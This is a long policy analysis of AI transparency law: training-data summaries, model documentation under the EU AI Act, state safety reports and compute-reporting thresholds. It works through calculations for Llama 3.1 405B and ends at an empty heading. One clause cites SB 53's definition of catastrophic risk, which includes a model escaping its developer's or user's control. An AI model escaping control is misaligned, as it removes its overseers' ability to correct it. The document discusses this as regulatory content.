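A developer is anyone who creates a generative AI system for the public or substantially modifies one, including by retraining or fine-tuning it (training a finished model a little further on specialised data). A small company that fine-tunes somebody else's model and offers the result to Californians may therefore have to publish a summary. The narrow exemptions cover systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity or the operation of aircraft, and systems made for national security, military or defence purposes and offered only to federal bodies.

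| | EU public summary | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who publishes | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Developers of generative AI for public use, including those who substantially modify a system |
| Amount of data | One of three bands for each data type | Number of data points, which can be a general range |
| Datasets | Names of large public datasets and of private ones whose use is public knowledge | Sources or owners |
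| Websites | Top 10% of domains crawled, with a shorter list for small companies | No separate topic |
| Licensed data | Whether there are licences, and for which data types | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets |
| Copyright and personal data | Possible parts of a general description | Whether the datasets include either |
| User data | Whether the provider used it, and from which products | No separate topic |
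| Synthetic data | Whether the provider used it, and which models made it | Whether the developer used it |
| Opt-outs and illegal content | Steps taken on each | No separate topic |
| Dates | Latest collection date and crawling period | Collection period and date of first use |

California's questions about copyright and personal information reveal little about a large model. Copyright is automatic, so nearly any developer that trains on the web will have to answer yes. The EU's list of domains is more useful because the answers can differ from one model to another. California's request for "sources or owners" could produce equally specific answers, but the statute doesn't define how detailed a high-level summary must be. xAI is challenging the law in court, arguing in part that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

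### OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the EU on 23 April 2026. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), dated 29 July, is a seven-page version of the EU form. An illustrator, a newspaper and a privacy regulator could each learn something from it, some more than others.

The illustrator learns that OpenAI trained on more than a billion images, from public sources, partnerships and AI models. The description mentions natural scenes, objects, people and diagrams, but she can't tell from it whether the images include artwork. More usefully, the summary names OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, and gives a crawling period of roughly 2018 to December 2025. If she runs her own website and has kept its visitor logs, she can search them for GPTBot. A visit would show that OpenAI could have copied her pictures, but not that it trained on them.

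She has no such logs if her work is on a portfolio site that somebody else runs. OpenAI also used third-party image datasets, which it doesn't name and which might contain copies of her pictures from any website. In the field for the top domain names, OpenAI describes kinds of site, such as technical repositories, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals", so she can't look up her portfolio site there.

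The summary is more useful to the newspaper because it names one dataset, Common Crawl. That archive has a public index, so the newspaper can check which of its pages the archive contains. OpenAI filtered the archive before training, so a match suggests that OpenAI may have used a page but doesn't prove it. The newspaper also learns that OpenAI looks for any available opt-outs addressed to GPTBot when it uses public web datasets, and that GPTBot is not designed to get around paywalls. If the newspaper later finds evidence to the contrary, it can quote this description to OpenAI.

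The summary helps much less with negotiating a licence. Asked whether it had commercial licences from copyright owners, OpenAI left "yes" and "no" blank and added a third box, "Other". It explained that it forms broad partnerships, which may include the right to display content or access to archives. The newspaper doesn't learn who the partners are or whether a competitor has a deal, although the EU form wouldn't have required names even if OpenAI had ticked "yes".

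The fields on user data are the most interesting ones for the privacy regulator. OpenAI answered "no" when asked if it had used people's interactions with the AI model, but "yes" for its other products, and gave ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex as examples. OpenAI may have taken "the AI model" to mean GPT-5.5 itself, which had no public users before its release, and counted conversations with earlier models under the second question. A regulator could ask OpenAI whether this is the reason. It could also ask what the "advanced data filtering processes" for reducing personal information remove and how much they miss, since the summary gives no figures.

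European data protection authorities can order a company to answer their questions, so even a vague summary can give the regulator a useful lead. The illustrator and the newspaper have to rely mostly on what OpenAI chose to publish, or go to court.

### Proposals for work-by-work disclosure

An illustrator couldn't learn from even a perfectly completed EU summary whether OpenAI used one of her pictures. The AI Office doesn't check this either, because it supervises the summaries without assessing individual works. Several legislators have proposed either making developers publish a list of the works they used or letting owners ask whether theirs were among them.

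California's AB 412 took the second approach. Under the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2025), last amended on 30 June 2026, an owner would send a developer proof of identity and the registration numbers of her works. The developer would have 30 days to search its training data for those works, including close copies such as a cropped picture or an excerpt from a book, and tell her which it found. Owners could make one request per model each quarter, for any number of works. If the developer didn't answer, and didn't put things right within 30 days of being notified, an owner could sue for the greater of $1,000 per violation or her actual losses. Each day of delay would count as a new violation.

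The bill covered only works registered with the US Copyright Office and certain sound recordings from before 1972. It exempted models whose developers had licensed all the copyrighted works for training or had trained only on free public datasets. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, stressed in a hearing recorded by CalMatters that the bill did not address whether or how developers could train models. The Assembly passed it by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*, but a Senate committee held it back on 13 August 2026. The legislative session has since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

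Two federal bills represent the two approaches, though neither has become law. The Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, which Adam Schiff introduced in the House of Representatives in 2024, would require developers to send the Copyright Office a summary of the copyrighted works used to train a model at least 30 days before releasing it. The office would put these summaries in a public database. The TRAIN Act would instead let copyright owners obtain a subpoena for a developer's training records if they believe in good faith that the developer used their work. If the developer failed to comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work.

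While Britain's Parliament was debating the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the House of Lords repeatedly voted for amendments that would have led to rules requiring developers to tell copyright owners which works they had used. Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the Lords, proposed the amendments. The government opposed them, and the House of Commons rejected them each time. The final Act required ministers only to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI.

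The European Parliament has made the most ambitious demands. Its resolution of 10 March, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), calls for an itemised list of every copyrighted work used in training, wherever the training took place. The EU's Intellectual Property Office could act as a trusted intermediary and notify owners. If a developer didn't disclose fully, courts would, under certain conditions, presume it had used the work in question unless it proved otherwise. Parliament also denied that information about which works a company used is a trade secret. The resolution passed by 460 votes to 71, according to ITIF's *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026), but it doesn't bind the Commission.

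### The problem of unrecorded ownership

A poem posted on a forum is usually copyrighted at once, without registration. A developer that scrapes the poem gets the text and a web address, but may have no way to know who wrote it, whether the poster copied it from a book, or whether the copyright has expired. Buick points out that even titles and authors' names are often wrong or missing in scraped data. Correcting them for millions of items could cost enough to drive out smaller developers.

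Limiting disclosure to registered works doesn't fully solve this. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list that a developer could compare with its data, according to *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), an Electronic Frontier Foundation article republished by Techdirt. Some owners also don't deposit a public copy. A software company, for example, can register its code without revealing it.

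This is a strong objection to the list that Parliament wants, because a developer would first have to decide which items were under copyright. It is much weaker against a system of requests, in which the owner identifies herself and her work and the developer looks only for that work. Developers already run similar searches when they remove duplicates from their training data. The foundation's article described AB 412 as requiring a list of all registered works, but the later text of 30 June does not require one.

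A developer can't tell from a registration number what a picture looks like, so to check an owner's request it needs a copy or a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the content that can match altered copies. AB 412 let developers ask for further information but protected owners from having to hand over a copy good enough to train on. A small thumbnail might be a workable compromise for pictures, but an equivalent for unpublished computer code is harder to identify. A match also shows only that the work was in the data, not that the person asking owns it.

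Business groups also argued that developers could face enormous penalties for failing to produce a perfect list, even if nobody had been harmed. The 30-day notice period, which Bauer-Kahan added in June, partly addresses this concern.

Developers could also get around the problem by publishing web addresses instead of owners' names. A developer that crawls the web knows, at least at the time, where it found each page, and owners could search the list for their own sites. But the list would be enormous and would reveal more to competitors than the EU's list of the top 10% of domains does. It would also omit works that the developer got from other people's datasets without their original addresses.

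Under Parliament's proposed presumption, a developer that kept no records would have trouble proving that it hadn't used a novel, so it would have a strong incentive to keep them in future. If the rule applied to old models, it could be harsh on a developer that had deleted its data for innocent reasons.

In a letter against AB 412, Alajaji (2026), also of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that the many pending lawsuits show that copyright holders are not powerless. That is true of the people and companies able to sue, but a free request would help an illustrator who can't afford a lawyer more than the right to bring an expensive case. It would also spare developers some lawsuits over works they never used.

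### Where the British and European reviews stand

The British government has not decided whether to impose a disclosure duty. In March 2026 it published the report that the 2025 Act required, dropped its earlier preference for letting developers train on copyrighted works unless owners opted out, and announced a review of how creators can control their work online. The review includes best practice on what it calls "input transparency". *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan's petition to Parliament, then called for a legal duty to disclose the works used in training. The government replied on 27 August that it was still considering what information would be useful to creators and what developers could reasonably provide.

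Ministers had still not published the review by 13 October, when the chair of the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee wrote to ask when it would appear (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). After a reorganisation of government departments, she also had to ask which minister was responsible for AI and copyright.

The European Commission is further along. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the Commission stood by its template but promised to explore other ways for copyright owners to get the information they need. It was also finishing a study of a central register of opt-outs, which would use digital fingerprints to recognise works wherever they appear online. The register would ease the ownership problem for works whose owners signed up.

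A call for evidence on new copyright legislation closed in June with 432 responses, according to Open Future's *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (2026). The Commission then ran a more detailed consultation from 29 September to 3 November. Its four subjects were AI, online piracy, payments to musicians and scientific research, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). Creative Commons, the organisation behind the widely used free licences, recommended creating an EU register of opt-outs and setting best practices for filling in the existing template in its submission, *Key Issues* (2026).

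Open Future used the consultation to question how far individual licensing can go. Its *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that the largest developers make deals with the largest copyright owners, and that no licensing market could cover most of the content used in training. It proposes a collective payment for creators instead. If the Commission adopted this proposal, an illustrator might get paid without proving that a developer used her pictures, but she would still need a rule closer to AB 412 to find out whether the developer had ignored her opt-out.

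## The case for standard technical documentation for regulators and customers

Competitors can read the EU's public summary, so it gives the amount of training text only in very wide bands. Supporters of confidential documentation would keep the public version short and send the detail to regulators and the companies that build products on a model, because they can act on it. Drug regulation divides information in much the same way. Manufacturers give regulators confidential details of their production methods and give patients a leaflet.

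Supporters also want a fixed format. A legal minimum helps small customers most, because a ten-person start-up lacks a bank's leverage to make a developer answer questions before it buys a model. A fixed list also makes it easier for a regulator to notice what a developer has left out. California's legislature used this argument for SB 53. The bill's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), state that not all developers were reporting in a way that was "consistent and sufficient".

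### What Annexes XI and XII require

The EU has the most detailed rules of this kind. *Article 53* of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep two sets of documentation. The first is for the AI Office and the national authorities that enforce the Act, which receive it only on request. The second is for downstream providers. Two annexes to the Act list the minimum contents.

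Annex XI covers the documentation for authorities. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, it begins with basic facts, such as the model's intended tasks, release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters. The provider must then describe how it trained the model, including its main design choices and the reasons for them. The entry on data covers:

- the type of data and their provenance
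- how the provider obtained and selected them
- curation, which means cleaning and filtering
- the number of data points and their main characteristics
- any methods for detecting unsuitable sources and biases.

The provider must also document the computing resources used in training, the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. If it doesn't know the energy consumption, it can estimate this from the computing resources used. Providers of models with systemic risk must add their evaluation methods and results, and describe any adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. These requirements apply "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so the provider of a small model can reasonably write less.

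The European Commission's *Annex XII*, the list for downstream providers, is shorter. It includes the intended tasks, the licence, the number of parameters, the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the tools needed to build the model into a product. It also includes the type, provenance and curation of the training data. It leaves out compute, training time, energy and the number of data points. Few customers need those figures to build a product, though one that reports its own carbon emissions might want the energy figure.

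Annex XII doesn't mention test results. Article 53 partly makes up for this with a general requirement that the documentation give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Model providers can still withhold trade secrets.

### The Model Documentation Form

The annexes list topics without specifying how much a provider must write about each. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, addresses this with a Model Documentation Form. The form covers all of Annex XII and the part of Annex XI that applies to every provider. A separate chapter of the code covers the extra documentation for models with systemic risk. Independent experts drafted the code with input from around 1,400 people.

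Most of the descriptions are short. The form's recommended lengths are 20 words for the model's architecture, 400 for the training process, 300 for how the provider obtained and selected its data, and 300 for curation. The provider reports the data's provenance by ticking boxes for web crawling, public datasets, private datasets, user data, synthetic data and data collected by other means.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has boxes beside each field that show who is entitled to see the information. Different recipients often get the same fact at different levels of precision. The table shows what each recipient would receive if Meta completed the form for Llama 3.1 405B.

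| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Order of magnitude (10²⁵ FLOP) | Nothing |
| Amount of text | 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens | 2 × 10¹³ tokens | Nothing |
| Parameters | 405 billion | 100 to 500 billion | 100 to 500 billion |
| Training time | Number of days, and days of chip use | One of four ranges | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | Megawatt-hours | Megawatt-hours | Nothing |
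| Types of data source | Ticked boxes | Ticked boxes | Ticked boxes |
| Curation | Description | Description | Description |
| Languages, subjects and regions in the data | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Measures to detect bias in the data | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | Nothing | Nothing | Description |

The rounding limits how well national authorities can check reported compute. The AI Office can multiply parameters by tokens by six and check that the result matches the reported compute. A national authority doing the same calculation with the rounded figures would get a range from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It could tell roughly how big the model was, but it probably wouldn't notice if the reported compute was half the true value.

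Downstream providers lose more. A company building a customer-service assistant in Estonian would not learn from its copy of the form how much Estonian, if any, the model was trained on. It could ask the developer, and companies that sign the code promise to answer follow-up questions within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances, if the customer needs the information to understand the model or to comply with the Act. But the developer might refuse on the ground that the mix of languages in its training data is a trade secret.

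Signatories must complete the documentation by the time they release a model in the EU, keep it up to date, and keep old versions for ten years after the release. If a fault appears years later, a regulator could use the old versions to see what the developer had written about its data at the time.

When the AI Office requests information, it must state its legal basis and purpose, and it can request only the fields strictly necessary for its work. The files otherwise stay with the developers. This reduces the risk that a single theft would expose several companies' secrets, although the AI Office will accumulate some secrets as it makes requests.

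### Who has signed, and what open-source developers are spared

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies and organisations that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta announced that it would not sign, citing concerns that the requirements would stifle innovation. The large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, are not on the list either. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show another way that its documentation meets the Act's requirements.

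Refusing to sign the code doesn't exempt a company from Annexes XI and XII. The company can't rely on the code to show compliance, and the Commission will assess whatever the company offers instead. Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance either.

Some open-source developers don't have to prepare either set of documentation. To qualify, they must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and publish its parameters along with information on its architecture and use. They still have to publish the summary of training content and adopt a copyright policy. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so a new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B would be unlikely to qualify under any licence.

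Part of this exemption is reasonable. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters and test it, so a form repeating those facts would add little. But nobody can tell from the parameters what data the model was trained on. A start-up that builds on a small open model has no legal right to a description of how the developer filtered the data, though it would have that right if it bought a closed model of the same size. The exemption would be easier to defend if developers still had to complete the curation field.

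### A bank and a bought model

Suppose a bank in Lisbon wants a program that reads personal loan applications and recommends whether to lend. It buys access to a general-purpose model and builds the rest itself. Under the AI Act, programs that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, so the bank will have to document and test its program thoroughly. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

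A model card in the 2018 format could give the bank the model's intended uses and its error rates for different groups of people, but the training data section might contain only the word "proprietary". Annex XII requires the developer to provide more, and some of that information would change what the bank does next.

If the developer has ticked the box for user data, it trains on material from people who use its products, so the bank will want a contract that rules this out before it sends any applicant's payslips. The description of curation might reveal that the developer removed pages containing account numbers and other financial details. Doing so protects privacy but may also have removed most of the bank statements from the training data, so the bank should check that the model can read a Portuguese one. The maximum input size determines whether a long loan file will fit in one piece.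 If it won't, the bank has to split the file and risks separating an applicant's income from her debts.

The Model Documentation Form also has a field for any earlier general-purpose model that the developer modified. If the developer fine-tuned another company's model, a customer such as a bank learns whose documentation to look for next.

The bank would still need a good model card, or its own tests, to find out whether the model treats applicants with foreign names worse than others. The form has no field for test results, and its description of measures against bias goes only to the authorities. A national authority checking the bank's program could obtain that description through the AI Office, so it might know more about the model's biases than the bank, even though the bank is the one that can correct for them. Withholding the description from the bank does not seem to protect any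 trade secret.

### Safety reports in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use training compute to decide who must report, but neither requires developers to report how much compute they used or any information about their training data.

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report when it releases a model above the compute threshold. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. The largest developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident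 must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

A reader can infer from such a report that the model took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, but not how much more. California covers training data separately, in AB 2013.

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Internal use matters because a developer may use a powerful model for its own research long before releasing it. Developers can black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details in their published reports, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full text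 for five years.

New York's law is now very similar to California's. Its governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 replacing the original text, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's list of items for the public report almost word for word. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, as in California, but a later violation can cost up to $3 million.

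New York also requires large developers to disclose their ownership. They must file a statement at least every two years with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If the company is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The office can consider additional reporting requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. It could plausibly use this power to require a compute figure without new legislation, but a list of the books in a training set would be much harder to justify on safety grounds.

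### South Korea and China

South Korea's main documentation duties apply to "high-impact" AI systems used in areas such as healthcare, hiring and lending. A company running such a system must be able to explain its results and provide a summary of the training data, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

South Korea's non-binding guidelines divide the documentation work between the developer and the company that uses its AI. As Eichen explains in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the developer records the format, size and quantity of the data, the criteria for collecting them, and how it processed them. The company using the AI writes the explanation for the public. Both must keep a file on their safety measures for five years and give it to the science ministry on request.

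If the Lisbon bank opened a branch in Seoul and used its lending program there, the guidelines would probably treat the bank as a developer, because it had built a general-purpose model into a high-impact system. It could then be responsible for documenting data it had never seen. Eichen advises companies in this position to ask their suppliers for documentation early. The bank might avoid this responsibility by having a loan officer review each recommendation and make the final decision, since the guidelines generally don't class a system as high-impact if human review is substantial.

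Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP have a separate duty to send documents on their risk management and incident response to the ministry within three months of determining that a model meets the law's criteria.

In China, providers of generative AI services must assess the safety of their service and submit a report as part of a filing procedure. The requirement is set out in a 2024 technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA translation). A national standard for the same purpose followed in 2025. It is aimed mainly at services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it covers the safety of both the training data and the model. It includes procedures for keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of the training data unless the developer has explicit permission. In the introduction to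 its translation of the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubts whether China can enforce the stricter measures, given how fiercely its AI companies compete and how fast they release models.

### What outsiders lose

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit that gave feedback on three drafts of the code's transparency chapter, thinks the EU's model documentation should be shared more widely. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of it but doesn't require them to. ODI's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?* calls for compulsory publication so that researchers, journalists and campaigners can examine a model's effects. It also warns that open text boxes encourage thin answers, and that a company could appear transparent while revealing very little.

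Outside criticism is one of the main ways documents improve. Blankvoort and colleagues graded five of the EU's public summaries against 242 criteria and planned a website to share the results. Nobody outside government could do that with Annex XI files. If a developer describes its bias checks in two uninformative sentences, only an official will know, and the official may lack both the time and the expertise to object.

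Supporters of confidentiality reply that developers would write less if everyone could read their documentation. OpenAI's public summary for GPT-5.5 supports this argument, since OpenAI described kinds of website in the field for domain names. Unlike researchers, a regulator can require a better answer. Providers face fines if they ignore a request from the AI Office or send incomplete or misleading information, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

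The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, had found the Office very cooperative until then. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). The Office has also opened a channel through which downstream providers can report problems, including documentation forms that are useless to them.

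This reply shows that confidential files can be useful, but it doesn't fully answer the point about comparison. Every provider fills in the same fields, so the AI Office could in principle compare their answers. But it holds only the fields it has requested, and it can request only what it needs for a particular task. This rule protects developers' secrets, but it also prevents the Office from collecting every form to look for outliers. The public can't judge whether the Office is reading the files carefully.

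Outsiders could learn more without everything being published. California must publish anonymised, combined information about safety incidents every year from January 2027, and the AI Office could do the same for compute and energy. The EU's Digital Services Act has a process for vetting researchers who request data from online platforms, which ODI cites as an example of law supporting independent scrutiny. A similar process could let a few researchers read model documentation under a duty of confidentiality. Developers can also publish voluntarily, as Hugging Face did when it released a public report in the EU's format soon after the code appeared.

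### Machine-readable formats and standards

The Model Documentation Form is a Word document, so an official who wanted to compare fifty models would have to open fifty files and copy out the figures. ODI recommends a machine-readable format, in which each answer has a standard label that software can recognise. A program could then sort models by energy use or flag any whose reported compute didn't match their size and number of training tokens. ODI also recommends describing datasets in Croissant, a machine-readable format that it helps to maintain. If the makers of public datasets used Croissant, a developer could copy their descriptions into its own records instead of reconstructing them.

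Labels alone won't make figures comparable if companies measure different things. One developer may count the energy used by failed training runs while another counts only the successful run. Article 53 lets the Commission set common methods for measuring compute and energy, to make the documentation "comparable and verifiable". Where it hasn't done so, each provider using the form describes its own method. Providers can rely on the code only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical specification. Companies that follow such a standard are legally presumed to comply.

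A Chinese standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 calls for developers to attach metadata to every sample of training data, including its web address or the name of the dataset or organisation it came from, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*. A developer that kept such labels could fill in most of the EU's provenance fields automatically. It could also search for an illustrator's web address and tell her whether it had trained on anything from her site.

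## The case for reporting training compute to the government

Regulators receive most model documentation after the developer has finished the model, and some of it only on request. Supporters of compute reporting want governments to learn about powerful models earlier, while officials can still prepare tests, ask how the developer guards the model against theft, or object to its release. Supporters also need a simple rule for deciding which developers must report, and nearly every law on powerful AI uses training compute.

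### Why compute can give early notice

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names four properties that make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. A government can keep people from getting chips but can hardly stop them from copying an idea. Officials can quantify computing power. Only a few companies design the chips, manufacture them or build the machines that print their circuits.

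A developer can also estimate its training compute months before it has a model to test, because it has to decide how big a model to build, how much data to use and how many chips to reserve before training starts. It can't report test results or numbers of users that early.

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a compute threshold should serve only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Officials would then use tests and other evidence to decide what precautions a model needs. Similarly, a tax authority might audit every company above a certain turnover without assuming that large companies cheat.

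The best-funded AI labs together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Other companies therefore have the hardware for a large training run, even if they haven't attempted one. This is a reason to base a reporting duty on the amount of compute used instead of on a list of well-known labs.

### Two ways to count operations

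A developer can calculate training compute from the design of the model or from the hardware that trained it. The calculation from the design is the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. For each token, the computer multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two of the six. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. For Llama 3.1 405B, this gives

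6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts, the formula should count only the parameters in use, because the computer performs no operations with the others. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Counting all the parameters would wrongly give 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold.

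The hardware calculation multiplies the time the chips spent on training by their peak speed and by the share of that speed they achieved. Chips never reach their peak for long, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 gives about 30.8 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip for the 405-billion-parameter model. An H100's peak speed for this kind of work is about 989 trillion operations per second, and Meta reported achieving between 38% and 43% of it. Taking 40%, and 3,600 seconds to the hour, the total is

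30.8 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is about 16% more than the first result, probably because the chip-hours include time when chips stood idle after a failure or did work outside the main run. The two results would match if the chips had averaged 35% of their peak speed over all the hours Meta counted. A discrepancy of this size rarely matters, because the legal thresholds are factors of ten apart.

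| Threshold | Where it appears | What follows | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU guidelines | The Commission generally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose | 380 times the threshold |
| 10²³ FLOP, mainly on biological sequence data | 2023 US order (revoked) | Reports to the federal government | Outside the category |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk and a duty to notify the Commission | 3.8 times the threshold |
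| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2023 US order (revoked), California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act | Reporting or safety duties, which vary by law | 38% of the threshold |
| 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 2023 US order (revoked) | Reports on the computing cluster | About 16% of the threshold, for 16,384 chips |

Llama 3.1 405B was one of the largest models of 2024, but it would fall below every US compute threshold for general models. Meta would have had to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

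### What the EU counts

A formula for calculating training compute leaves open which work to count. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes all computation meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the long first phase of training), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let providers estimate training compute from the model or from the hardware. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%, so either of the Llama figures would be acceptable. Providers also count the compute for later training, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from graded results, but not the compute for tests that only measure the model.

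Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can greatly increase the total for a small model. Suppose a developer has Llama 3.1 405B write a trillion tokens of training data and trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Training the small model takes 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. Generating the data takes about 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, because the large model performs two operations per parameter for each token it writes. The EU method counts both, so its total is around eighteen times as high as the training run alone. That total is still less than a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, even though the small model has learned from a model well above it.

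The guidelines also cover companies that fine-tune somebody else's model. A company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and the model is classed as having systemic risk, it uses a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold instead. An ordinary business adapting a model to its own documents would use far less than either amount.

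California's SB 53 counts compute from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, but doesn't mention synthetic data. The same model could therefore have a higher compute total under EU rules than under California's. A developer that reports to both governments needs to record each component separately.

### The US order of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first American attempt to make companies report large training runs. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. These models are usually smaller and might help someone design a pathogen.

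Companies had to tell the government about training they were doing or planning, who owned the model's parameters, and how they protected the parameters from theft. They also had to share the results of adversarial tests. No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP when Biden signed the order, so it was meant for the next generation of models.

The order separately required owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and total computing power. A cluster qualified if its machines were in one data centre, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 101,000 H100 chips. At 40% of its peak speed, such a cluster could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 29 days. The government could learn from these reports who was able to train a very large model before anyone had planned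 one. Cloud companies could also report on their customers.

These thresholds were provisional. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports from any company that had carried out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or acquired a qualifying cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then send the company questions, with 30 days to answer. The proposal raised the network speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

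The six-month window was the most useful part of the proposal. A company that decided in January to start training in May would have had to tell the government in its next quarterly report, due in April. Under a rule about completed models, officials would have learned of the training several months later.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the Commerce Department never finalized the rule. Congress has not passed a replacement. The reporting requirement is hard to judge because companies filed under the order for only about a year and the government published little about what it learned.

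### The EU's two-week deadline

Under EU rules now in force, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total before the main training run begins, so a provider that plans a large run can't wait until it reaches the threshold before notifying the Commission.

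If 16,384 chips had worked on Llama 3.1 405B throughout, training would have taken about eleven weeks and passed 10²⁵ FLOP after about three. If the deadline ran only from that point, the notice would have been due about halfway through training. Under the actual rule, Meta would have had to notify the Commission before training or soon after it began, because the planned run was large enough to cross the threshold.

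The provider can argue in its notification that the model doesn't pose systemic risk despite its compute. If the Commission disagrees, the extra safety duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, after considering evidence such as the model's test results, the kinds of input it handles and how many users it has. The law uses compute much as Heim and Koessler recommend, to decide which models officials examine first.

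Accurate early notice has become harder to give because developers now continue training models for months after the main run. A developer might plan a pre-training run of 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, expecting to stay below the threshold, then decide to use another 5 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning because it is working so well. The developer would have to notify the Commission at that point, but might already have a capable model.

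### Proposals before Congress

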